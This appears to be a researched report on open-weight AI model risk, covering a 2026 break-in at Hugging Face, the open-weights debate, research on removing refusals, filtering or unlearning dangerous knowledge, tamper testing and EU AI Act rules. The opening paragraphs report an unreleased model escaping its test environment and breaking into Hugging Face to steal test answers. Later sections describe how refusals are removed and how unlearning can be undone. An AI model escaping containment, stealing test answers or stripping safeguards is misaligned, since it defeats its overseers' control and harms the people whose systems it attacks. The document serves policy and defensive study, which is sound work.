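In July 2026 a break-in gave Hugging Face its own reason to value open models. An AI agent system got into the company's servers over a weekend, and staff had to work out what it had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading hosted models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

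The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. They finished in hours what would usually take days.

A few days later, it emerged that the attack came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had been testing on hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off. The programmer Simon Willison explained on 22 July 2026 that the model had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. He called the episode the strongest case so far that unequal access to models makes software harder to defend. Keeping this closed model's weights secret had not prevented the attack.

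That is good evidence for letting defenders run capable models themselves, but much weaker evidence for publishing copies without refusals. Hugging Face names the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai published and mentions no change to its weights, so an unaltered open model was apparently enough. Hugging Face also says the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Hosted providers could solve part of the problem by identifying defenders. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest models for hacking tasks to people in special access programmes. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting such access than those who study defence. A victim who joins one of these programmes must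 still send sensitive data to another company.

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, a group of companies published a letter in defence of open weights. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, counted 25 signatories that day. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the copy on Microsoft's website, listed more than 270 by 3 August. They include Microsoft, Nvidia, Hugging Face and Perplexity, along with Google and Meta, whose models the Financial Times had investigated two months earlier.

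The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations use advanced AI cheaply, prevent dependence on a single supplier, and allow many outsiders to find faults. They point out that closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways outsiders may not detect. They concede that a developer loses control of a model once its weights are released, and that altered versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that a ban would deprive defenders of models as capable as those attackers use.

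Many of them would also profit from that outcome. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia gains from every model that runs on its chips, whereas Anthropic, which did not sign, makes money by selling access to closed models. OpenAI also sells access to closed models but signed, so a company's business does not fully predict its position. These interests are a reason to examine each side's claims more carefully, but they don't make either side wrong.

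### The critics' reply

Anthropic responded three days after the letter appeared. According to Willison's summary in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the company says it has never called for a ban on open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Axios reports that he also argues a developer cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them.

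This seriously weakens the letter's comparison with open-source software. When outsiders find a flaw in a shared program, its users install the fix because the flaw puts them at risk, but someone who has deliberately removed a model's refusals does not want them restored. Outside scrutiny may help the developer train a better model next time, but it does not change the copies already in use.

Some critics think the problem has no technical solution. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. This shows that some limit must be possible in principle, but not that current models have reached the point where one is needed. The letter's signatories oppose "premature restrictions", which does not rule out later ones.

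Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* (2026) presents the danger as a national security problem. It argues that when Chinese companies release weights, dangerous abilities could spread to groups that no government controls. It recommends restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would slow the development of new models but leave existing ones in circulation.

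Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions would achieve much because, he told Hall, malicious users could get comparable models elsewhere. His objection is strong against a rule that covers only American developers, but weaker against rules for platforms that host models from every country.

The two sides also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more. The Financial Times puts open models six to twelve months behind the leading closed ones. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses may therefore stay ahead of attackers who use open ones. That advantage helps only if companies install the fixes in time, and it doesn't help against misuse that older models can already support, such as writing convincing phishing emails.

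### What separates the two uses

Similar methods can remove DeepSeek's censorship or a model's refusals of harmful requests. Perplexity removed the censorship with further training, which can also remove refusals of harmful requests. Multiverse says it isolated and deleted the weights behind the censorship, and Wei and colleagues did something similar to Llama 2's refusals of harmful requests.

Removing censorship and removing refusals in general differ in scope, and the difference can be measured. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 political questions and 90 of 100 harmful requests. After an alteration aimed at censorship, it might refuse 5 of the political questions and 88 of the harmful requests. After a general removal of refusals, it might refuse 5 of each. Anyone with the original and altered models can run this comparison. It would be the most useful test of R1 1776 and R1 Slim, but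 neither company has published one.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found separate refusal directions, which suggests that a developer might remove one kind of refusal and weaken the others only slightly. Removing a refusal exposes the answer the model would otherwise have given, so it may not correct slanted answers. A model that has learned a false account of an event may need training on a true one.

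But a narrow alteration isn't necessarily a good one. Removing only a model's refusals to write malware would score as well for precision as removing its political censorship. A criminal might want such a model, and so might Hugging Face if someone broke into its servers again. The weights would be identical in both cases, so measuring them couldn't show which use was legitimate.

The decision therefore depends on a judgement about the restriction and the people it affects. Multiverse says "technical neutrality" guides its work, yet it had to decide that users should get answers about Taiwan and that other refusals should stay. That was a defensible political choice, because R1's refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square protects a government from criticism, whereas a refusal to help with a biological weapon protects people who might otherwise be killed. Evidence can inform such judgements, for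 instance by showing whether an answer gives someone a practical way to hurt others that they could not easily find elsewhere.

The harder cases lie between these two. Adults may want sexual fiction that a model refuses to write, and security researchers may want working attack code. Governments also disagree about which speech is dangerous, and Chinese officials could call R1's restrictions a safety measure.

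GitHub, a site for sharing software, forbids projects that are designed for or encourage the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges whether a project breaks this rule partly by how the project is configured and marketed. GitHub could therefore treat two identical files differently because their uploaders presented them differently. That makes sense when the description reveals an uploader's purpose, but a careful uploader can describe a harmful project in neutral terms.

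A platform could combine the two kinds of evidence by requiring anyone who uploads an altered model to state which refusals they removed and to publish refusal counts for political, harmful and harmless prompts, before and after the change. Perplexity could then show whether R1 1776 still refuses the non-political requests that R1 refused, and the platform could limit access to copies that refuse nothing. The platform would still have to decide which refusals matter, and the requirement would not affect people who alter models on their own computers.

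## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights before release

An upstream developer can't stop people from removing a published model's refusals, but it can limit what they gain by doing so. If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals reveals little about the subject. Developers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training text, making a finished model unlearn it, and confining it to weights that they delete before release.

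### Knowledge behind the refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability refusals hide. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion weights, before and after removing the safeguards. They estimated each model's knowledge with WMDP, nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. They also measured how often each model complied with openly dangerous requests. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to score the model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is how much that score rises when the safeguards are removed.

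Among the Llama models, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent at 1 billion weights to about 85 per cent at 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from usually below 5 per cent to as high as 95 per cent. The intact models therefore looked about equally safe at nearly every size, even though their underlying ability kept growing. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

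The score is rough. A model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would get 0.25, because each question has four options. The raw score therefore understates the growth in the Llama models' knowledge, which doubled from 30 to 60 points above guessing. But Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the score may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones.

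### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could reduce the dangerous knowledge that remains in a model's weights even when the model refuses to share it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text, and the others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

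The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. About 92 per cent of the web documents passed this stage because they contained too few of the terms. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, then rejects any of the rest that it classifies as hazardous. Even when the researchers applied both stages to all the text, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

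The strict version removed everything the word search flagged, without using the second stage. The looser version did the same for the web pages that made up most of the training data, but used both stages for a final phase richer in scientific text. The table gives the results in percent. Guessing would score 25 on either biology test.

| Model | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
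|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strict filter | 8.4 | 9.4 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Looser filter | 8.4 | 5.0 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

Both biology tests come from WMDP. For the version that shows the answer options, the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question. For the version that hides the options, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so the model could not compare the answers.

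The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown. Clues in the wording of the options may explain some of that margin.

Filtering hardly reduced ordinary ability. General knowledge scores fell by less than 2 points, and scores on two tests of common sense changed by less than 1 point. Scores on a reading test rose by 7 points under the looser filter, which suggests that chance differences between training runs can be larger than the filter's effect.

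However, even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to remove. It scored 53 per cent on the full set of WMDP biology questions, slightly below the smallest Llama in the safety-gap study.

### Teaching the removed subject again

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on papers about hazardous biology, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which is over ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. The test ended there, so it didn't show how much more training would break the models' resistance.

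The researchers also trained the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. This quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

The researchers ask whether 10,000 training steps is enough. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost, so they expect the main obstacle to be finding good text to train on. They note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to create. Some of that money paid for test questions, which an attacker would not need. But real weapons information would be harder to gather than the papers in WMDP, which are a fairly harmless substitute for it.

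An attacker can also skip the training and put the information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the matching abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with text in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for a paper can also read it, so the model may add little. This point is less reassuring when the task requires combining and explaining many papers.

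### Other subjects and larger models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical knowledge out of the training data as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering individual tokens removed as much of the unwanted ability as filtering whole documents, with less harm to other abilities. Across a hundredfold range of model sizes, filtering was more effective on larger models. For the largest, they estimate that it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

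*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data hurt performance on tasks about viruses, generally more so in larger models. Both results are encouraging, because the safety-gap study found that refusals hid more dangerous capability as models grew. But neither result comes from repeating the biological-threat experiment on a larger chat model.

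In the closest case at that scale, OpenAI's researchers found a filter ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. It is hard to tell why, because developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how they chose it.

Filtering may also leave knowledge in a form that ordinary questions don't reveal. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a biological model trained on filtered data. Without changing the model, the researchers could predict how harmful a virus would be from the model's internal activity, about as well as they could with a model trained on unfiltered data. Their other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can also restore filtered abilities. Casper and colleagues add that language models sometimes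 infer facts that harmless text only implies.

Earlier attempts to filter toxic text out of training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge found in few documents, but not on dispositions such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

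### Unlearning and rounding

Filtering requires training a model from scratch. Unlearning starts from a finished model and usually trains it to make the unwanted text less likely, with a penalty for changing its behaviour on other text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that after unlearning, models still kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83 per cent after ordinary 4-bit quantisation. The experiments used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, so they measured memory of published text and not dangerous skills.

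The cause is the rounding. A common formula for storing a weight w with N bits is

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.8/8 = 0.1, so every weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If unlearning changed one weight from 0.32 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, so the two values round to about 0.319 and 0.331 and remain different.

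Designers of unlearning methods keep changes to the weights small because larger ones would damage the model's other abilities. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that, with standard methods, more than 99.9 per cent of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. Quantising the treated model therefore produces almost the same file as quantising the original, and that file still contains most of the knowledge. A developer who quantises the model only to fit it onto a phone could restore the knowledge without knowing it had been there.

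In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) confirmed the problem on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Storing the model at 4 bits restored forgotten content, but storing it at 8 bits did not. None of the seven methods they compared achieved thorough forgetting, good general ability and resistance to quantisation at once.

Newer methods do better in their designers' own tests. *KUDA* (2026) reports that hazardous knowledge did not return when the model was stored at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit storage made the model somewhat less useful. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested recall of the same news articles and novels. One of its four scores rose by 9 points after 4-bit storage, but stayed below that of a model trained without the text. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights that can shift slightly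 in any direction without bringing the knowledge back.

Surviving quantisation doesn't mean that unlearning will survive fine-tuning, which can push the weights much further in whatever direction restores the knowledge.

### Deleting weights reserved for one subject

Researchers who search a finished model for the weights behind a behaviour often find them scattered. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid the search by choosing before training which weights will store particular knowledge. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology.

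Normal training uses each piece of text to adjust every weight. In this method, articles labelled as biology adjust only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, the method switches the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which is a form of pruning.

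This arrangement tolerates labelling mistakes better than a filter does. If a filter misses a biology article, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. With reserved weights, an unlabelled biology article still mostly adjusts the weights that already respond to biology, so deleting those weights later removes much of what the model learned from it.

Shilov and colleagues measured this in a separate experiment by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model retained about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The share of Spanish that leaked into the rest of the network shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

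The researchers also retrained each Wikipedia model on biology until it predicted biology articles as well as a model that had never lost its knowledge of the subject.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that removed biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million tokens |
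| Reserved weights, then deletion | 92 million tokens |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and an attacker would need two thirds of that amount to undo the deletion. Reserved weights lasted as long as the stricter filter and preserved more knowledge of related subjects such as medicine.

The method needed 5 or 6 per cent more computing to reach the same general knowledge (the paper gives both figures). That much extra computing would cost a leading developer a large sum. The method is also unproven at that scale. Even the Wikipedia model has less than a twentieth as many weights as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The researchers measured how well it predicted biology articles, not whether it could help with a dangerous task. Biology also made up nearly 4 per cent of the training text, probably a larger share than dangerous material would.

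### Testing resistance to tampering

Developers need to test these protections before they publish the weights. *TamperBench* (2026) tests defences meant to preserve refusals, and assumes that the attacker has full access to the weights. It runs many kinds of attack to find the worst result, and counts an attack only if the altered model keeps its ordinary abilities.

Most research on tampering concentrates on fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues this is too narrow. It tests three open-weight models, including one that learned safe behaviour during its original training and one designed to break down under hostile fine-tuning. Attacks through the prompt or the model's internal activity, which require no training and cost less, substantially raised the share of harmful replies. The paper recommends testing prompts, internal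 activity and weights before release.

These results concern harmful replies in general, so they don't show that such attacks can produce knowledge a model never had. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments give mixed evidence. Manipulating the filtered models' internal activity raised their scores when the answer options were shown but not when they were hidden, so it may have improved their guessing more than their knowledge of biology.

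A test of dangerous knowledge also has to distinguish ignorance from refusal, because a model that scores badly by refusing may score higher once someone removes the refusals. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares its own model with twelve other open models, and on some of its biology tests it uses another model to identify refusals separately from wrong answers.

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, names careful selection of training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques. The audits should include hostile fine-tuning to estimate the worst case. The Institute also suggests releasing a model in stages and watching how people use it before publishing the weights. It warns that no current method offers a hard guarantee.

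In their survey, Casper and colleagues likewise put the selection of training data first among five research areas, followed by training that resists tampering and tests of altered models. They argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make that difficult. The two recommendations are not independent endorsements of *Deep Ignorance*, because the institute took part in that study and the study's two lead researchers also led the survey.

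### What absence protects, and whom it affects

Removing a refusal exposes an answer the model could already give. If the model lacks the knowledge, an attacker has to find it and supply it through training or the prompt. Quantisation can undo unlearning, but it can't restore knowledge the model never learned.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights is therefore the stronger protection, but only against misuse that depends on scarce knowledge. It protects less when good papers are easy to find or the model can search the web. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open problem comparing models with and without the dangerous knowledge on complex real tasks when both have search tools. Leaving out knowledge also doesn't prevent phishing emails, which any fluent model can write. A developer would still want the model to refuse, and to use methods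 that make refusals survive pruning, because these cover requests that filtering the training data cannot.

Much of the harm from filtering falls on people with good reasons to ask about biology. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". In one test, more than half of the documents the list flagged were harmless. Using the second stage at a less cautious setting removed 0.94 per cent of web documents instead of 8.4 per cent, so the strict filter probably discarded a lot of ordinary science. A virologist could notice the loss even if the model's average score on general knowledge barely changed.

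Such a user can't recover the knowledge by rephrasing a question or proving who they are, as they sometimes can when a model refuses. They can supply the relevant papers in the prompt, because the model can still use information it is given there, which also limits the protection. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could connect it to a restricted library for trusted users.

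Narrower filters would reduce the loss. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes excluding only the topics with the highest risk, which make up a tiny share of biomedical knowledge. Drawing that boundary accurately across billions of documents is difficult, and the token filter and reserved weights are both meant to limit the damage from errors.

Reserved weights also let a developer produce two models from one training run. The developer could publish the version without the hazardous knowledge and offer the complete one to vetted researchers. Keeping the complete version on its own servers would be safer than sending researchers the weights, because a single leaked copy would make the deletion pointless.

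## The European Union's rule on when a modifier becomes a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A company that prunes, edits or fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of a new model. The Act does not specify when this happens, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a working test, based mainly on how much computation the change took. Under this test, pruning a model, correcting a fact in it or removing its refusals almost never makes anyone a provider.

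### What a provider has to do

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with that much computation.

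The European Commission lists the basic duties in its questions and answers on the guidelines. A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers that release a model and its weights free of charge under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative.

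These duties are mostly about information. The technical documentation must include test results, but none of them requires a model to refuse harmful requests.

Duties to reduce risk apply only to models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the provider from these duties. Safeguards don't take a model out of the group either, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not remove it.

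The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

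### One third of the original training

Under the guidelines, a downstream developer becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indicator of such a change.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computing it took to train the original model and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant general threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it doesn't.

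A modifier who becomes a provider takes on limited duties. The documentation has to cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data used for it. The original provider keeps its own duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that both companies may therefore have to comply.

The rule is stricter if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the altered model is just as capable, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties as well. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large alteration will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller alterations, including the removal of refusals.

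The rule applies only to modifiers other than the original developer. If the original developer prunes or quantises its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle, and the developer has to keep the documentation up to date. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model, whether the rule applies may depend on who controls the weights.

The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the one-third threshold is only an indicator. A company that removed the refusals from a model with systemic risk might change that risk significantly with very little computing, so the Commission could argue that it had become a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, stresses that each case needs its own assessment. But the Commission's questions and answers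 say that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing, so a company that stayed below that threshold would have good reason to believe it was not a provider.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but the one-third threshold is in the guidelines, not in the Act. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. This is probably a mistake, since the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

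### The line in numbers

For a language model that uses all its weights on every token, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. About two of the six operations run the model forwards, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights.

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is one third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴.

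To prune the same model with Wanda, someone might use 128 sample texts of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in all. Scoring the weights only requires running the model forwards, which takes about 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 262,144 = 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly one 57-millionth of the threshold. Even this computing may not count, because for models without systemic risk the Commission counts only computing that directly contributes to updating the weights.

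Pruning followed by retraining comes slightly closer to the threshold. Training an 8-billion-weight model on the same 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so its threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. Pruning the model to 4 billion weights and retraining it on 100 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, or 1 per cent of the threshold. If the retraining uses distillation and the operations used to run the larger model also count, the total rises to 4 × 10²¹, still less than 2 per cent.

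When an alteration leaves the number of weights unchanged, P cancels out of the comparison. The modifier then becomes a provider by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, a threshold of 5 trillion in both examples. If the modifier first halves the number of weights, the threshold doubles to 10 trillion tokens, since each token takes half as much computing. Pruning therefore lets a modifier train on more tokens before becoming a provider, even if the pruning has already damaged the model's safety properties.

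Hostile fine-tuning also falls far below the one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, after an original training run of 550 billion tokens. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the amount needed to reach the threshold.

The substitute thresholds can be much stricter. If the modifier of the 70-billion-weight model could neither find out nor estimate how much text the original developer used, the threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² operations, equivalent to about 79 billion tokens of further training instead of 5 trillion. Modifiers therefore benefit when developers publish their token counts. Pruning alone would still take about 900,000 times less computation than this lower threshold.

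### Comparing behaviour directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research centre, propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed. They describe two ways to do it, and prefer the one based on capability profiles. A profile records how difficult a task the model can handle in each of four broad areas of ability. The difference between two profiles is their L1 distance, the sum of the differences in each area:

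d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Suppose a model's levels are 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.5 before pruning and 3.8, 3.5, 2.4 and 4.4 afterwards. The distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.9. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest difference alone, 0.6, because it includes every change. It also lets a regulator add up successive losses. If a second round of pruning lowered the levels by another 0.5 in total, the distance from the original would be 1.4.

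However, gains and losses cancel out. If retraining raised the third level from 2.4 to 2.9, the distance from the original would fall to 0.4. A pruned and retrained model could therefore have nearly its old profile even if its refusals had changed.

The other approach compares individual answers. The two models take the same multiple-choice test, and a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probability agreement) calculates how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

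CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose the original and the pruned copy each get 70 of 100 four-option questions right and give the same answer to 90 of them. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 × ⅓ = 3 per cent. The expected agreement is therefore 0.52, and CAPA is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.79. The models have the same accuracy and could have identical capability profiles, yet CAPA shows that some answers have changed. The pruned Phi-3.5-mini also changed many answers while its average stayed steady.

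That example treats each model as certain of its answers. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so even an unaltered copy can score 0. If a model always gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and each of the three wrong ones 0.1, its observed agreement with itself is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, the same as the expected agreement. A regulator would therefore have to measure how well the original agrees with itself before interpreting the score of an altered version.

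Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure, because they consider that choice a policy decision. They prefer comparing capability profiles to comparing individual answers, because the law defines general-purpose models by how broad their capabilities are and because comparing answers depends more on the choice of test. They accept that, under their preferred measure, a change affecting only a few specific tasks would not create a new model.

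### What each measure would miss

The study lists pruning and quantisation among the alterations that affect behaviour, but it does not test its measures on altered models. The table gives the results expected from the experiments with each kind of alteration.

| Alteration | Above the compute line? | Different capability profile? | Lower answer agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with little loss of ability | No | Hardly | Hardly, on ordinary test questions |
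| Changing one fact with ROME | No | No | Only if the test asks about that fact |
| Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with Wanda | No | Perhaps slightly | Yes, if the test includes bias questions |
| Storing a model at 4 bits per weight | No | Perhaps slightly | Probably, where the model was unsure |
| Pruning so heavily that the model stops working | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining on more than a third as much text as the original | Yes | Probably | Probably |

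A capability profile would flag the ruined model, which is of little use to anyone, and miss the one that has lost its refusals. Answer agreement is more sensitive, and a regulator could choose questions on a subject that concerns it. But multiple-choice tests don't show whether a model will write a harmful answer when asked, and in Ferrara's experiments they missed stereotypes that appeared in open-ended replies.

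Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise this gap, noting that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, may change while its abilities stay the same. Refusal is one such propensity. They suggest adding a propensity profile to the capability profile but leave this to future work. The propensity profile would be the most important part of the test for the alterations that have caused most concern.

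They also consider judging an alteration by simple facts about it instead of by tests. A regulator could measure how storing weights at 8, 6 and 4 bits changes the profiles of several models, then set a limit in bits. This may be practical for quantisation, where the number of bits is a rough guide to the damage. The equivalent measure for pruning, the share of weights removed, would be misleading. Removing 2.4 per cent of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights eliminated most of its refusals in one experiment, while removing about half preserved nearly all of them in another.

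### The case for counting compute

The strongest argument for the compute threshold is that companies can tell whether the rules apply to them. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that firms should find it fairly easy to check whether a model is covered. A modifier needs only the sizes of the two models and the two token counts, and a 30 per cent margin of error is acceptable. Testing behaviour would take more work, and Pacchiardi and colleagues themselves expect it to be moderately burdensome unless someone finds reliable shortcuts.

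The threshold also spares small firms. The European Commission says most fine-tuning and minor modifications will carry no provider duties, so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive regulation. Because the threshold is relative, it doesn't penalise people who work with small models. A fixed number of operations would allow far more retraining of a small model than of a large one.

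A lower threshold might also achieve less than it seems to. A modifier who became the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model would have to document the alteration and the data, and releasing the model as open source would remove most of that documentation duty. Users might learn that someone had pruned the model, but the modifier would not have to restore lost refusals.

The main weakness is that computing measures the effort behind an alteration, not its effect. The Commission reasons that an alteration of this size will use a lot of data and change the model significantly, which is plausible, but a significant change need not take that much computing. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so whether an alteration adds or removes a skill matters as well as how much computing it uses. In their table of possible indicators, they mark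 the amount of computing as not applicable to quantisation.

The European Commission justifies the relative threshold on the grounds that modifications typically involve further training. That describes fine-tuning, but not pruning or editing, which can alter a model with little or no training. The Commission also acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". The rule will cover companies if they begin to retrain other developers' models on trillions of tokens, but growth in computing power won't bring a ten-minute removal of refusals any closer to the threshold.

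### A different test for high-risk systems

The AI Act has a separate rule for products that use AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education or medical devices. The law calls these high-risk systems. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements for accuracy, robustness and human oversight, among others. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines what happens when someone later changes the system.

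A change is a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The amount of computing used to make the change does not matter. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of what counts as a new system, which needs a new assessment.

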